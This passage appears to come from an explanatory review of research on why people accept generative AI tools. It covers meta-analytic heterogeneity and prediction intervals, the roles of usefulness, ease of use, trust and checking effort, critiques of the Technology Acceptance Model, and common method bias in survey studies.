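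An I² of 96% doesn't measure how large the differences are, because it is only a proportion. As *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* explains for medical treatments, an I² of 90% can occur when all the effects are large and beneficial or when they range from beneficial to harmful. I² also depends on sample size. If every survey had 5,000 respondents, sampling error would be so small that true correlations with a standard deviation of only about 0.05 would push I² above 90%.

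Readers need a prediction interval to see how much the effects differ between studies. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012), in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*, describe it as the region where about 95% of true study effects should lie. A confidence interval shows only the uncertainty in the average effect, so with enough studies it becomes very narrow, however much their results differ.

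Santini and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation. Correlations can't go above 1, so statisticians first stretch the scale with Fisher's transformation, which turns 0.558 into 0.630. On this scale, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.233, and the standard error of the average is about 0.044. The prediction interval is:

0.630 ± 2.05 × √(0.233² + 0.044²) ≈ 0.14 to 1.12

That range converts back to correlations of about 0.14 to 0.81, so usefulness might account for 2% of the variation in intention in one new setting and 65% in another. The confidence interval of 0.495 to 0.615 does not show this spread.

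The same calculation for Diao and colleagues gives a range from about −0.07 to 0.71. The true effects in their analysis vary about as much as those in Santini and colleagues' analysis, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the stretched scale and an I² of 95%. The range includes zero because Diao and colleagues' average effect is lower. Yet their fail-safe N is 6,224, about 60 times the customary minimum of 105 for 19 studies.

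*Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* reports I² values from 80% to 99%, and its prediction intervals include zero for four of the six links. The link from usefulness to intention is probably one of the four, because its confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.41, based on 11 to 20 studies, implies a prediction interval whose lower end is at zero or slightly below.

These figures are path coefficients, and the coefficient for usefulness can be zero in a model that also includes attitude, even if usefulness shapes that attitude. A zero therefore doesn't mean that people plan to use tools they consider useless.

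The prediction intervals are approximate because they assume that true effects follow a bell curve, and because the estimate of the spread is uncertain with only 19 or 29 studies. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises researchers to read them with caution even where the method works well on average. The conversions that Roth and colleagues criticise may also have distorted the spread. But unless the intervals are badly wrong, neither 0.56 nor 0.39 is a safe forecast for the next survey.

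### The ranking recurs

In every row of the table, usefulness has a stronger link with intention than ease of use or social influence does. This pattern is the best evidence for the model, and it holds among students, among university teachers and in the more mixed ChatGPT studies. Davis found the same order for usefulness and ease of use in 1989, with office software.

This is a success for a theory from the 1980s. The meta-analyses are partly independent. Santini and colleagues and Diao and colleagues probably share some surveys, but the July meta-analysis includes only work from 2026, and Diao and colleagues finished their search long before then. Perceived usefulness predicted intention more strongly than ease of use or social influence in two separate sets of student surveys, and with two different statistics.

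Usefulness's lead over ease of use is modest in places. In Santini and colleagues' data, the confidence interval for ease of use runs from 0.410 to 0.560 and overlaps with the one for usefulness. Attitude correlates more strongly with intention than usefulness does wherever both appear, which is unsurprising, since a favourable view of using a tool is already close to a plan to use it. In the ChatGPT studies, the tool's credibility, meaning how far people trust its output to be accurate, also has a stronger correlation with intention (0.600) than usefulness does.

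In a single survey, ease of use can predict intention better than usefulness does. Diao and colleagues list a coefficient of 0.204 for ease of use and −0.033 for usefulness among 499 students in Peru. *From Prediction to Pedagogy* (Daruwala, 2026) reviewed 29 studies of students and found usefulness and performance expectancy to be the dominant predictors. But across the whole set of beliefs, those that theorists consider central did not consistently predict best.

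Daruwala's review includes one survey of 156 students in Pakistan with a coefficient of −0.677 for usefulness and 0.797 for perceived stress. The predictors may have overlapped so much that the regression could not separate their effects, which can produce a large positive coefficient for one and a large negative coefficient for another. This explanation is more likely than the literal reading, that students were less inclined to use a chatbot because they found it useful.

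The ranking is a reasonable guide for deciding what to ask about first, and it puts usefulness at the top. It doesn't support a forecast such as "raising perceived usefulness by one standard deviation will raise intention by 0.36". Such a forecast would require the coefficient to hold for a new group of people, which the prediction intervals make doubtful, and the link to be causal, which these correlations can't establish. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* likewise finds the usual ranking of predictors but calls a single coefficient "a poor guide to any new setting".

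### Useful for which task?

Part of the variation may arise because a single usefulness rating covers many tasks, and respondents in different surveys may have different tasks in mind.

In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026) asked about general and task-specific usefulness in the same questionnaire. They studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's office programs, at the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German applied research organization with around 32,000 employees. In May 2024, Fraunhofer gave licences to 550 employees. Its institutes and central units had nominated them to resemble the whole workforce. In November and December, 40 administrative and 66 scientific employees answered the survey.

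Five general questions covered performance, effectiveness, workload, productivity and speed, on a scale from −3 to +3. Administrative staff rated Copilot 0.94 on average, and scientific staff rated it 0.42. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). Administrative staff also rated the quality of the output higher (0.88 against 0.26). By the following spring, both groups rated Copilot as more useful, and the gap between them had narrowed (1.35 against 1.09) to a difference that could easily be due to chance.

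Nine further questions asked how useful Copilot was for particular kinds of work:

- Searching for information, analysis and writing text received the best ratings, with administrative staff more positive than scientists.
- For creating media content, both groups were close to neutral.
- Administrative staff found Copilot clearly helpful for getting feedback, while scientists rated it lower and became less positive by spring.
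- For learning, ratings were muted. For keeping up to date and for networking, they were neutral or negative.

Administrative work at Fraunhofer includes payroll, financial controlling and facility management. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that Copilot suits structured, text-based tasks, which would explain why these employees took to it sooner. This explanation is plausible but untested. Each task had only one question, the groups were small, and employees who liked Copilot were probably more willing to answer. Schmidt and colleagues chose not to run significance tests on the nine tasks, because so many comparisons would have produced false positives.

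The study doesn't measure how well usefulness predicts intention, since the questionnaire had no questions about intention. It does show that a general usefulness score can hide differences between tasks. The five general questions had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97 in the first survey, but this doesn't prove that usefulness is one thing, because all five are about a person's work as a whole. People can give almost perfectly consistent answers to them while finding Copilot helpful for writing and no help with networking.

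Asking people for a single rating of a chatbot's usefulness can weaken the correlation between perceived usefulness and intention to use it. Suppose a housing analyst would rate a chatbot 7 out of 7 for smoothing her prose and 1 for checking arrears figures, while a colleague would rate it 4 for both. If each of them averages across the two tasks, both answer 4. But the analyst has a reason to open the chatbot every day, while the colleague has little reason to open it at all. The survey then records the same usefulness for two people with different intentions.

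If the analyst instead thinks only of her prose when she answers, she gives a 7 and plans to use the chatbot, which raises the correlation. So the strength of the link may depend on how respondents read the word "useful", and marketing students could easily read it differently from chemistry lecturers. None of the meta-analyses isolates this effect, so its share of the variation is unknown.

Fishbein and Ajzen's rule that a question should match the behaviour suggests asking about one task at a time. *Understanding nursing students' acceptance of generative AI-assisted e-picture book creation* asks about one very narrow task and reports a correlation of 0.86 between usefulness and intention. This is weak evidence for the benefit of a narrow question, because every pair of scales in the survey correlated at 0.86 or more, and attitude and intention correlated at 0.98. The students barely distinguished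 between the beliefs, which the study itself raises as a possible measurement problem.

Acceptance of AI also depends on more than the task. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results on the acceptance of AI from more than 119,000 people. Acceptance depended on the AI's capability, its role, the breadth of its expertise, how human it seemed, the context and the user. When a question about usefulness names only "AI" or "ChatGPT", respondents have to make their own assumptions about most of these. Asking the housing department's staff separate questions about drafting reports and checking arrears would at least show which of the two jobs they have in mind.

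## Ease of use, trust and the other beliefs added for AI

The housing analyst can type a request into her chatbot in ten seconds and then spend an hour checking the arrears figures in the reply. On a questionnaire about whether the chatbot is easy to use, she could honestly answer 7 or 2, depending on whether she is thinking of the typing or the checking. Davis defined ease of use as freedom from effort, but he didn't specify which effort counts. This ambiguity hardly mattered with a 1980s word processor, because most of the effort lay in learning the commands, and a command did the same thing every time.

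### Easy to ask, hard to check

Generative AI moves effort from producing work to delegating and judging it. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes how people have to decide what to hand over, phrase the request, evaluate the answer and often repeat these steps. The demands may grow as AI systems take on longer tasks, because users get fewer chances to step in and more depends on their first instructions. *Why it is worth making an effort with GenAI* (2025) gives the example of a student who puts little effort into the prompt for a coding exercise and more into checking and fixing the code later.

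Software practitioners interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said the extra work arose because they are accountable for the code, no matter who or what wrote it. One, who read the results line by line, reported having to "work harder" with AI.

Surveys give a rough idea of how much time checking AI output takes, though all of them rely on workers' own estimates. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes one in which AI users saved about 11 hours a week but spent more than six checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. The software company Workday surveyed 3,200 employees and estimated that they lost about 37% of the time they saved, according to Quartz. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that workers use 66% of AI outputs as they are or with minor revisions. These results are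 compatible because someone can spend half an hour checking a draft and find nothing to change.

Some theorists have responded by widening the definition of ease of use. *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (Costa, Aparício and Aparício, 2026) defines it as freedom from cognitive effort, including the effort of writing prompts, interpreting output and fitting the tool into a workflow. The paper also mentions checking the output as part of ease of use, but it formally defines the skill of checking as part of a separate variable, AI literacy. An employee who struggles to check a chatbot's answers could therefore score low on either ease of use or AI literacy.

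Most surveys still use questions close to Davis's, about learning the tool and getting it to respond. This may make effort look less important than it is. If nearly everyone finds typing easy, most answers will be near the top of the scale, and a rating that barely varies can't predict much. The effort of checking may also affect ratings of usefulness rather than ease of use. An analyst who spends an hour checking a ten-minute draft will probably call the chatbot less useful. Researchers would have to ask about prompting and checking separately to test this.

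The pooled ChatGPT data offer weak evidence that ease of use now does less to raise usefulness than it once did. Davis expected ease to raise usefulness, and in Santini and colleagues' data the two correlate at 0.532. That would also be the path coefficient if ease were the only predictor, but it is 0.106 in their full model, which also uses credibility, enjoyment and social influence to predict usefulness. Davis reasoned that operating the system is part of the job, but with a chatbot that part may be so small that making it easier gains little. Another possibility is that people who like ChatGPT rate everything about it highly, and that the enjoyment and credibility ratings capture this general goodwill.

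Ratings of ease also change over time. Among the scientific staff whom Schmidt and colleagues surveyed, Copilot's average rose from 0.74 in the first survey to 1.31 the following spring, on the scale from −3 to +3. Practice or improvements to Copilot could explain the rise.

### Mental load and four ratings of the system

The model in *Digital Adoption of Generative AI Tools*, a Saudi survey of 1,001 active users, adds mental load, the cognitive strain of working with the tool, as a cause of both usefulness and attitude. Users who felt more strain found the tools somewhat less useful (a path of −0.180), but the path from ease of use to usefulness was about twice as strong (0.379). The path from usefulness to attitude was 0.530, and the path from attitude to intention was 0.697.

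The published coefficients for attitude, 0.389 for ease and −0.159 for mental load, appear to be total effects rather than direct ones, because multiplying them by the remaining links to use (0.697 × 0.749) gives exactly the total effects on use that the study reports, 0.203 and −0.083. About −0.095 of mental load's −0.159 comes through usefulness (−0.180 × 0.530), which leaves a direct effect on attitude of only about −0.06.

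The model also includes four "system attributes" as moderators, each of which strengthens or weakens one link:

| Attribute | What respondents rated | Link it changes | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output quality | The tool gives accurate, reliable answers | Mental load → usefulness (weaker) | 0.133 |
| Transparency | It explains its answers clearly | Usefulness → attitude (stronger) | 0.144 |
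| Friction reduction | It cuts out unnecessary steps | Attitude → intention (stronger) | 0.179 |
| System integration | It works well with tools they already use | Intention → self-reported use (stronger) | 0.115 |

For users who rate output quality as average, a one standard deviation increase in mental load is associated with a drop in usefulness of 0.18 standard deviations. The drop is only about 0.05 (0.180 − 0.133) for users whose quality rating is one standard deviation above average, and about 0.31 for those one standard deviation below. This makes sense, since people will put up with a tiring tool if the answers are good.

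The study's measures are weaker than its model. It measures each attribute with a single statement about what the user believes, and it did not test whether the tool's answers were accurate or its explanations clear. The measures of mental load and ease of use also overlap. One of the two mental load questions asks whether using generative AI takes high mental effort, and one of the two ease questions asks whether interacting with it does not take a lot of mental effort. The −0.180 may therefore be partly the old ease-of-use effect with its sign reversed. Oddly, the study reports only low correlations between mental load and the other scales, perhaps because some respondents agreed with both statements.

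The larger model clearly outperformed plain TAM. It explained 68% of the variation in attitude and 64% in self-reported use, and it predicted usefulness, attitude, intention and use with smaller errors. The test used out-of-sample predictions, in which researchers estimate a model on some respondents and predict the answers of others. This is better evidence than a rise in explained variance, which extra predictors produce almost automatically. But those other respondents had filled in the same questionnaire, and the larger model used more of each person's answers to make its predictions. The result therefore shows that the added ratings help predict the other ratings, but not that a more transparent chatbot would win more users.

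### Where the added beliefs go

In Davis's scheme, any further belief is an external variable, so it should influence intention only by changing usefulness or ease of use. Santini and colleagues built their model of ChatGPT adoption this way:

| Added belief | Effect on usefulness | Effect on ease of use | Total effect on intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.286 | 0.266 | 0.20 |
| Enjoyment | 0.264 | 0.237 | 0.19 |
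| Social influence | 0.226 | 0.266 | 0.17 |

The last column is calculated from the published paths. Credibility's total effect on usefulness, including the part that passes through ease, is 0.286 + (0.266 × 0.106) ≈ 0.314. Ease has a path of 0.393 to attitude, so credibility's effect on attitude is (0.314 × 0.345) + (0.266 × 0.393) ≈ 0.213. Its effect on intention is then (0.314 × 0.360) + (0.213 × 0.431) ≈ 0.20. The three beliefs' plain correlations with intention are much higher, from 0.50 to 0.60, because people who trust ChatGPT also tend to enjoy it and to think that others approve of it.

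### Trust

Trust is often a broader idea than credibility, which concerns only ChatGPT's output. *Factors influencing medical students’ adoption of AI educational agents* defines trust as a student's belief that an AI agent is reliable, accurate and secure.

Researchers disagree about where trust belongs in the model. In the study of medical students, trust raises expected performance, on the reasoning that students must trust an agent's specialized knowledge before they can learn from it. In the pooled model of *The Role of Trust and Attitudes in the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, usefulness leads to trust, which then leads to intention. *The influence of college students' AI literacy on perceived usefulness* treats trust as a moderator that buffers against worries about risk and about systems whose workings students can't see. All three accounts are plausible. The housing analyst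 may find the chatbot useful because she trusts its figures, or she may have come to trust them because it has served her well for months. A single survey can't show which came first, for the same reason that it can't show whether usefulness leads to intention or the reverse.

TAM has a bigger problem if trust predicts intention among people who find a tool equally useful and equally easy to use, because Davis hypothesized that those two beliefs are enough. In *Supporting creative agency*, a study of generative AI in art education, trust had the strongest direct association with intention, at 0.425, ahead of expected performance. An art student may well expect an image generator to save her time and still not trust it with her work. However, the trust questions were mainly about the tool as an instrument, with only a small part on artistic value, so some of that association may reflect something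 close to usefulness.

Trust also lacks a standard questionnaire like the one Davis supplied for usefulness. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) gathered 63 questions from six existing scales, some about trust in machines and some about trust in other people, then used interviews and focus groups to find what those scales had missed. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) uses ten questions in three groups. Among 934 people, higher overall trust was associated with more frequent use of AI (0.308) and a wider range of uses (0.178). But when all three groups of questions were included in the same analysis, higher scores on one group were associated with less frequent and narrower use. Two surveys of trust can therefore disagree because their questions cover different parts of it. Overall trust was also much more closely related to how well people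 said they understood AI (0.690) than to how much they used it.

### Enjoyment and social influence

In UTAUT2, enjoyment (called hedonic motivation) affects intention directly, while in Santini and colleagues' model it acts through usefulness and ease of use. *Exploring graduate students’ acceptance and use of generative AI* (Yıldırım-Samuk and Altay, 2026) found that enjoyment, habit and expected performance all predicted students' intention. People have an obvious reason to return to a chatbot they enjoy, but it is less clear why enjoyment would make it more useful for a task such as writing a report on rent arrears. Enjoyment may lead people to experiment until they find good uses for the chatbot, or they may enjoy it because it gives useful answers.

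The path from social influence to usefulness is more intuitive. A colleague's recommendation is evidence that a tool works, and a colleague who already uses the tool can show others how, which would also make it easier to use. But survey answers about social influence are ambiguous because they record what respondents think other people want, and an enthusiast may assume that her friends share her enthusiasm. Researchers would have to ask the friends to find out whether they do.

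### Anxiety and risk

There is much less evidence on AI anxiety, which is discomfort, fear or uncertainty about dealing with autonomous systems. Santini and colleagues wanted to cover such reactions more fully but found too few studies of anxiety or ethical concerns to pool.

In TAM3, computer anxiety is a cause of perceived ease of use, which fits someone who is afraid of making mistakes on a computer. Someone who fears that a chatbot will mislead her or take over her job may have no trouble operating it. Her anxiety could lower how useful she thinks it is, or lead her to avoid it even if she thinks it is useful. *The influence of college students' AI literacy on perceived usefulness* links anxiety to usefulness instead of ease of use. That link seems to fit these fears better, though a direct link from anxiety to intention would also make sense.

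Perceived ethical and legal risk covers worries about privacy, copyright, bias and similar harms. In *The Risk Paradox and Trust-Mediated Adoption of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues describe research on medical AI as inconclusive about the relative roles of perceived risk and trust. The better evidence comes from experiments that compare how people respond to an AI and to a human doing the same task. When Li and colleagues pooled these experiments, acceptance of AI relative to humans was 0.23 standard deviations lower for tasks involving sensitive personal data and 0.20 lower for tasks involving moral judgement. The housing analyst's tenant records would count as sensitive data. These figures describe kinds of task, though, and don't measure how worried any participant was.

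### One full extended model

Dagtekin and Kabakuş (2025), in *Human–Technology Interaction in Generative AI*, reviewed 69 studies and concluded that researchers need to look beyond usefulness and ease of use to factors such as curiosity, cognitive load, scepticism about algorithms and trust in AI as a source of knowledge. But they included only studies that already combined an acceptance belief with a concept such as trust or curiosity, so they could not have found that usefulness and ease of use are enough.

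Sun and Alkwaldi (2026), in *Toward a New Model of GenAI Acceptance*, proposed a model that brings many of these additions together. They presented it at the Americas Conference on Information Systems (AMCIS). It combines TAM and UTAUT with four beliefs about generative AI:

- **Perceived creativity.** For the housing analyst, this might be the belief that the chatbot suggests ways of presenting the arrears problem that she would not have thought of.
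- **Reliability concerns.** She may worry that it will invent a figure.
- **Ethical and legal risks.** She may worry about pasting tenants' names into it.
- **Trust.** She may be willing to rely on it all the same.

Sun and Alkwaldi argue that generative AI differs from earlier systems because it works as a partly independent collaborator that helps people create but also produces false information. They plan to test the model using a survey and structural equation modeling, with intention and actual use as outcomes, but have no results yet.

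Some of these beliefs will be hard to separate in the survey. If trust includes the belief that a system is reliable, then questions about trust and reliability concerns are close to opposites, much like the mental effort questions in the Saudi survey. Pitts and Motamedi had difficulty distinguishing trust from usefulness with only five predictors, and the new model will have eight if it keeps all four of UTAUT's determinants. The coefficients could then vary considerably between samples, even if the model as a whole predicts well.

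### "Usefulness is useful"

Researchers had been adding beliefs to TAM for years before ChatGPT, and in *Quo vadis, TAM?*, Benbasat and Barki (2007) asked what the field had gained from it. After 17 years of studies, they considered the central finding, that perceived usefulness strongly influences use, almost certain. But they complained that few researchers had tried to find out what makes a system useful.

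By 2007 researchers had added trust, self-efficacy, job relevance, image, computer anxiety and playfulness to the model, and had justified each one. But each addition explains one belief by another. Even labels that sound like properties of a system, such as visibility, stand for what users believe about it. Benbasat and Barki summed up the field's main lesson as "usefulness is useful". If a software company learns that people who trust its chatbot find it more useful, it still doesn't know whether to add source links, shorten the answers or improve the underlying model.

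They also thought the repetition looked like progress, although hundreds of papers used the same scales, found the same paths and mostly confirmed earlier results. In their view, TAM had become a safe topic to publish on. It is much easier to theorize about how two beliefs relate to each other than to work out how a design feature changes either of them.

Benbasat and Barki also object to the number of versions of TAM. Unlike the Theory of Reasoned Action, which lets researchers identify the relevant beliefs in each study, TAM fixes two in advance and gives no rule for adding others. Researchers therefore have to justify each extension from scratch, and the field ends up with many models and no agreement on which to use. UTAUT was supposed to solve this problem, but Benbasat and Barki thought it had brought the field "full circle", because its social influence and facilitating conditions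 are much like the social pressure and sense of control in the Theory of Planned Behavior.

They recommended going back to that theory, though they admitted that it leaves out emotion and habit. They also wanted researchers to follow users over several stages, define use more broadly, develop a theory of what makes systems useful, and measure usefulness objectively where possible. They cited examples of the kind of knowledge they wanted. One that designers can use is the finding that decision makers who would not act on an expert system's advice without understanding it were more willing to adopt the system when it could explain its reasoning.

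### The replies

Goodhue (2007), in *Comment on Benbasat and Barki's "Quo Vadis TAM" article*, agreed that researchers had overworked the model but defended its achievement. Goodhue argued that the information systems field had badly needed a convincing explanation of why individuals use systems, and that TAM had provided one. Goodhue partly blamed doctoral training for the overuse. Students learn that research must be "theory-based", and many take this to mean finding an existing theory and adding something small to it.

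Goodhue proposed starting with the task. It makes little sense to refine a hammer before asking whether the user wants to drive a nail or saw a plank. In this account, the fit between task and technology is probably the main determinant of usefulness. Perceived fit affects whether people use a system by shaping its perceived usefulness, while actual fit determines whether using it improves their performance.

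People can like and use a tool without doing better work. Goodhue cited a study of US tax agents who had received a new software package and liked it. The agents who used its word processor and tax calculator more did better work, while those who used its database and spreadsheet more did worse. Overall use had no measurable link with performance. A chatbot that drafts good prose but invents arrears figures could produce the same pattern, and adding a question about trust would not reveal it.

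Lim (2018) gave a fuller defence of TAM in *Dialectic Antidotes to Critics of the Technology Acceptance Model*, treating it as a base to which researchers should add whatever the setting requires. Usefulness and ease of use remain the core, and the additions may include enjoyment, affordability, resistance to change, social pressure, privacy and trust. This answers the charge that TAM is too narrow, but it does not resolve the problem of rival versions, because Lim offers no test for when to stop adding factors.

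Lim's advice on method is more helpful. TAM researchers had relied on regressions, and Lim urged them to run experiments that change a product's design or interface and observe the effects on perception, intention and use. Such experiments would meet Benbasat and Barki's main objection. Lim also discouraged testing the same propositions with the same methods on similar people within a short time, which many student surveys about ChatGPT have done.

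### Studying features instead of beliefs

Most AI extensions remain open to the 2007 objection. Sun and Alkwaldi's planned survey would relate beliefs to other beliefs. The Saudi study tested its predictions on held-out respondents, which is a real improvement on only reporting which paths were significant. It would be more convincing if the researchers had fixed the coefficients in one survey and used them to predict the answers in another country or a later year. Even then, designers would not learn what to build from a better forecast of people's ratings.

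Li and colleagues came closer, because they coded features of the AI itself. Their 287 results came from 136 experiments and quasi-experiments. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to a human doing the same task, by 0.15 standard deviations. The features accounted for some of the variation around that average:

| Feature of the AI | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all other variables |
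|---|---|---|
| More capable than humans at the task | 0.260 | 0.475 |
| General-purpose, not specialized | 0.060 (n.s.) | 0.278 |
| Carries out decisions instead of advising | −0.171 | −0.335 |
| Human-like appearance or language | −0.150 (n.s.) | −0.376 |
| Users can see how it works | −0.199 (n.s.) | −0.255 (n.s.) |
| Reliable, with low error | 0.052 (n.s.) | −0.078 (n.s.) |

Here "n.s." marks results that were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Capability had the largest positive coefficient, which fits TAM's emphasis on usefulness. Seeing how the AI works had no statistically significant effect. This does not fit well with the Saudi finding on transparency, but it is weak evidence because only seven of the 287 results came from systems that showed their workings. A company choosing between an AI that advises and one that acts could use these results more directly than a coefficient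 for trust.

These experiments do not yet show what each feature does. They generally assigned people at random to face either an AI or a human. The coefficients for features compare different studies, which also differed in their tasks and participants, and this is probably why several coefficients change so much between the two columns. Li and colleagues also coded an AI as highly capable when it was *perceived* as more capable than humans, so one of the features is actually a belief.

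The housing department could run a cleaner test by randomly giving half its staff a chatbot that links every arrears figure to its source record, and the other half the same chatbot without links. It could time the checking, count the errors staff miss, and then ask everyone about trust, ease of use and usefulness. If the links cut the checking from an hour to ten minutes and the usefulness ratings rose, the department would know which feature to pay for, and the ratings would help explain why more people used the chatbot. Davis's 1985 equations already allowed for this, because the first term in the equation for each belief was the effect of the system's features.

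## How far the questionnaire itself produces the results

A survey respondent usually rates a chatbot's usefulness, its ease of use and her own intention to use it, all on the same scale and within a few minutes. Her beliefs are one reason those ratings correlate. She may also tick high numbers whatever the question, or like chatbots in general and let that affect every answer. Correlation caused by measuring everything with one method is called common method variance. The wording can add to the correlation too, since people who read carefully will answer two questions alike if the questions mean nearly the same thing.

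Straub and Burton-Jones (2007), in *Veni, Vidi, Vici*, argued that the links in TAM may be partly artefacts of method. Replying to Benbasat and Barki, who had treated the model's main finding as almost certain, they objected that nobody had tested it well for common method bias. The charge is serious because such bias would also explain the model's long record of replication, since hundreds of studies using the same kind of questionnaire can all reproduce the same artefact.

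### How a shared method creates a correlation

Researchers separate the effects of people's beliefs from the effects of the survey method by measuring several traits, each with several methods, and comparing the correlations. In *Common Method Bias*, Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2023) averaged the results of seven large analyses of this kind. About 41% of the variation in answers reflected what the question was meant to measure, 24% reflected the method and 33% was random error.

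Those shares allow a worst-case calculation. Suppose a survey has two scales of six questions about two completely unrelated beliefs, and the same method influence affects all twelve questions equally. Two questions from different scales then correlate at 0.24. Averaging the six answers removes most of the random error but none of the method influence, so the correlation between the scales is higher:

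0.24 / (0.41 + 0.24 + 0.35/6) ≈ 0.34

Two unrelated beliefs would correlate at 0.34, and each scale would have a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.92. Results from real surveys are probably less extreme, because method influences differ from question to question.

Many researchers use Harman's single-factor test to check for method bias. They run a factor analysis, which groups questions by how strongly the answers correlate, and conclude that bias is present if a single factor emerges. Chin, Thatcher and Wright (2012), in *Assessing Common Method Bias*, point out that the test doesn't control for method effects and that a single factor is unlikely to emerge anyway. In the example above, two clear factors would emerge and the data would pass, even though method accounts for the whole correlation between the scales.

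The method of measurement can also lower a correlation. If the usefulness ratings come from a questionnaire and the measure of use comes from the system's records, the two methods have little in common, so the part of each measure that comes from its method acts as noise.

### How much it matters for TAM

Malhotra, Kim and Patil (2006), in *Common Method Variance in IS Research*, give the reassuring estimate. They used a marker variable, which is a question that should have nothing to do with the others. If it correlates with them anyway, that correlation (m) serves as an estimate of the method effect, and the usual correction to an observed correlation (r) is:

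corrected correlation = (r − m) / (1 − m)

Malhotra and colleagues reanalysed 216 correlations from information systems research and concluded that common method variance inflates correlations by about 0.10 or less. Most of the correlations stayed significant after correction. Santini and colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.56 between the usefulness of ChatGPT and intention to use it. Subtracting the full 0.10 would leave about 0.46. The correction (r − m)/(1 − m), where r is the observed correlation of 0.56 and m is the 0.10 attributed to method variance, gives 0.51.

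Sharma, Yetton and Crawford (2009) came to the opposite conclusion in *Estimating the Effect of Common Method Variance*. They compared studies of usefulness and usage by how susceptible each study's pair of measures was to the effects of a shared method. Susceptibility is high when the same person gives two agree–disagree ratings at the same time, and low when a rating is paired with an objective record. Differences in method accounted for more than 56% of the variance in the observed correlations.

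That figure means that method explains more than half of the differences between studies, not that more than half of any one correlation is false. It applies to usage, not intention. Some of the differences may have another cause. A log of sessions and a person's own sense of being a heavy user aren't quite the same thing, so a log could correlate less with usefulness for that reason alone.

Sharma and colleagues reasonably object that nobody has established the marker variable's validity. A marker question about the respondent's commute, for example, would pick up a habit of ticking high numbers but not a general liking for chatbots, which is the more worrying bias in a survey about them.

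Estimates from the wider social sciences vary just as much. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2003 review in which predictors explained about 35% of the variance when common method variance was present and about 11% when it wasn't, equivalent to correlations of 0.59 and 0.33. They also describe a 1987 analysis that called the threat possibly "mythical", and a reanalysis of the same data two years later that found plenty of method variance. Researchers were still arguing about this when Podsakoff and colleagues reviewed the debate. The published correlations between usefulness and intention are probably too high, but the excess could be anywhere from negligible to large.

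### When two questions mean nearly the same thing

Questions that overlap in meaning are a separate problem, because they produce correlated answers even from unbiased respondents. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone who strongly agrees that today is Monday. That person will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, so a researcher learns nothing about people by correlating the two answers. Likewise, someone who likes working at a company will probably say that they don't want to quit.

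Arnulf and colleagues used only text to measure the similarity in meaning between survey questions about leadership, motivation and work. This similarity explained 60–86% of the variance in the correlations between people's answers, although the method failed on a personality test. Questions also overlapped in meaning across scales that researchers had separated using factor analysis.

Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, tried this on TAM. They worked as follows:

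1. They took 84,836 articles from four business publications and, separately, 162,929 articles from nine general newspapers, all from 1998–2007. Another project had collected the articles because they mentioned the chief executive of a Fortune 500 company, not because they were about software.
2. They counted how often each word appeared in each article, gave common words less weight, and compressed the resulting table into 500 dimensions. This technique, latent semantic analysis, turns each word into a list of 500 numbers. Words that tend to appear in the same company get similar lists, even if they never appear together.
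3. They added up the lists for the words in each of Davis's questions, so that each question also had 500 numbers.
4. They correlated the questions' lists with each other. A survey has one row of data per respondent. This data set had one row per dimension, so its 500 rows contained no people at all.

Gefen and Larsen then repeated Davis's 1989 analysis. They removed four of the fifteen questions because these did not fit clearly into one group. The other eleven grouped into usefulness, ease of use and intended use in both sets of articles. Regressions on the text explained 53% of the variance in intended use in both sets.

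The table compares these results with Pitts and Motamedi's student survey, using standardised coefficients worked out from the published correlations.

| | Business articles | General newspapers | 229 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease → usefulness | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Usefulness → intention | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ease → intention | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Explained variance of intention | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

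The match at 0.67 is luck, since the questions differ, but the order of the coefficients is harder to dismiss. Meta-analyses have repeatedly found that usefulness predicts intention better than ease of use does. This looked like the best evidence for TAM, but the same ranking appears here without any respondents.

This may be because all six of Davis's usefulness questions and all three intention questions mention the respondent's job, while none of the ease-of-use questions does. The intention questions ask people to assume that the program is available "on my job". They are also one sentence repeated three times with different labels on the answer scale, so their alpha of 0.97 in the business articles is unsurprising.

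Gefen and Larsen meant their result partly as praise for Davis, who had pretested the questions by asking people to sort them into groups. The same groups appear in ordinary English. Gefen and Larsen also suggest that journalists and survey respondents share some knowledge of the world, and that writing reflects it. If easy tools are more useful, articles about work may associate the two ideas for that reason. A correlation found in text may therefore be real, even though it exists before anyone has an opinion about the technology in question.

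### Where the text falls short

A result in the same paper limits the objection. Davis never published his raw data, so Gefen and Larsen used a 2003 survey about buying books and CDs online, whose published correlations cover every question. They analyzed its questions using the same two sets of articles and fitted a covariance-based structural equation model, a stricter test than Davis's regressions.

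| | People | Business articles | General newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease → usefulness | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Usefulness → intended use | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Ease → intended use | 0.31 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Explained variance of intended use | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With text alone, Gefen and Larsen recovered the path from ease of use to usefulness almost exactly, although the explained variance of usefulness was 0.48 in people and only 0.34 and 0.30 in the articles. They hardly recovered the path from usefulness to intended use, and the text explained almost nothing about intentions.

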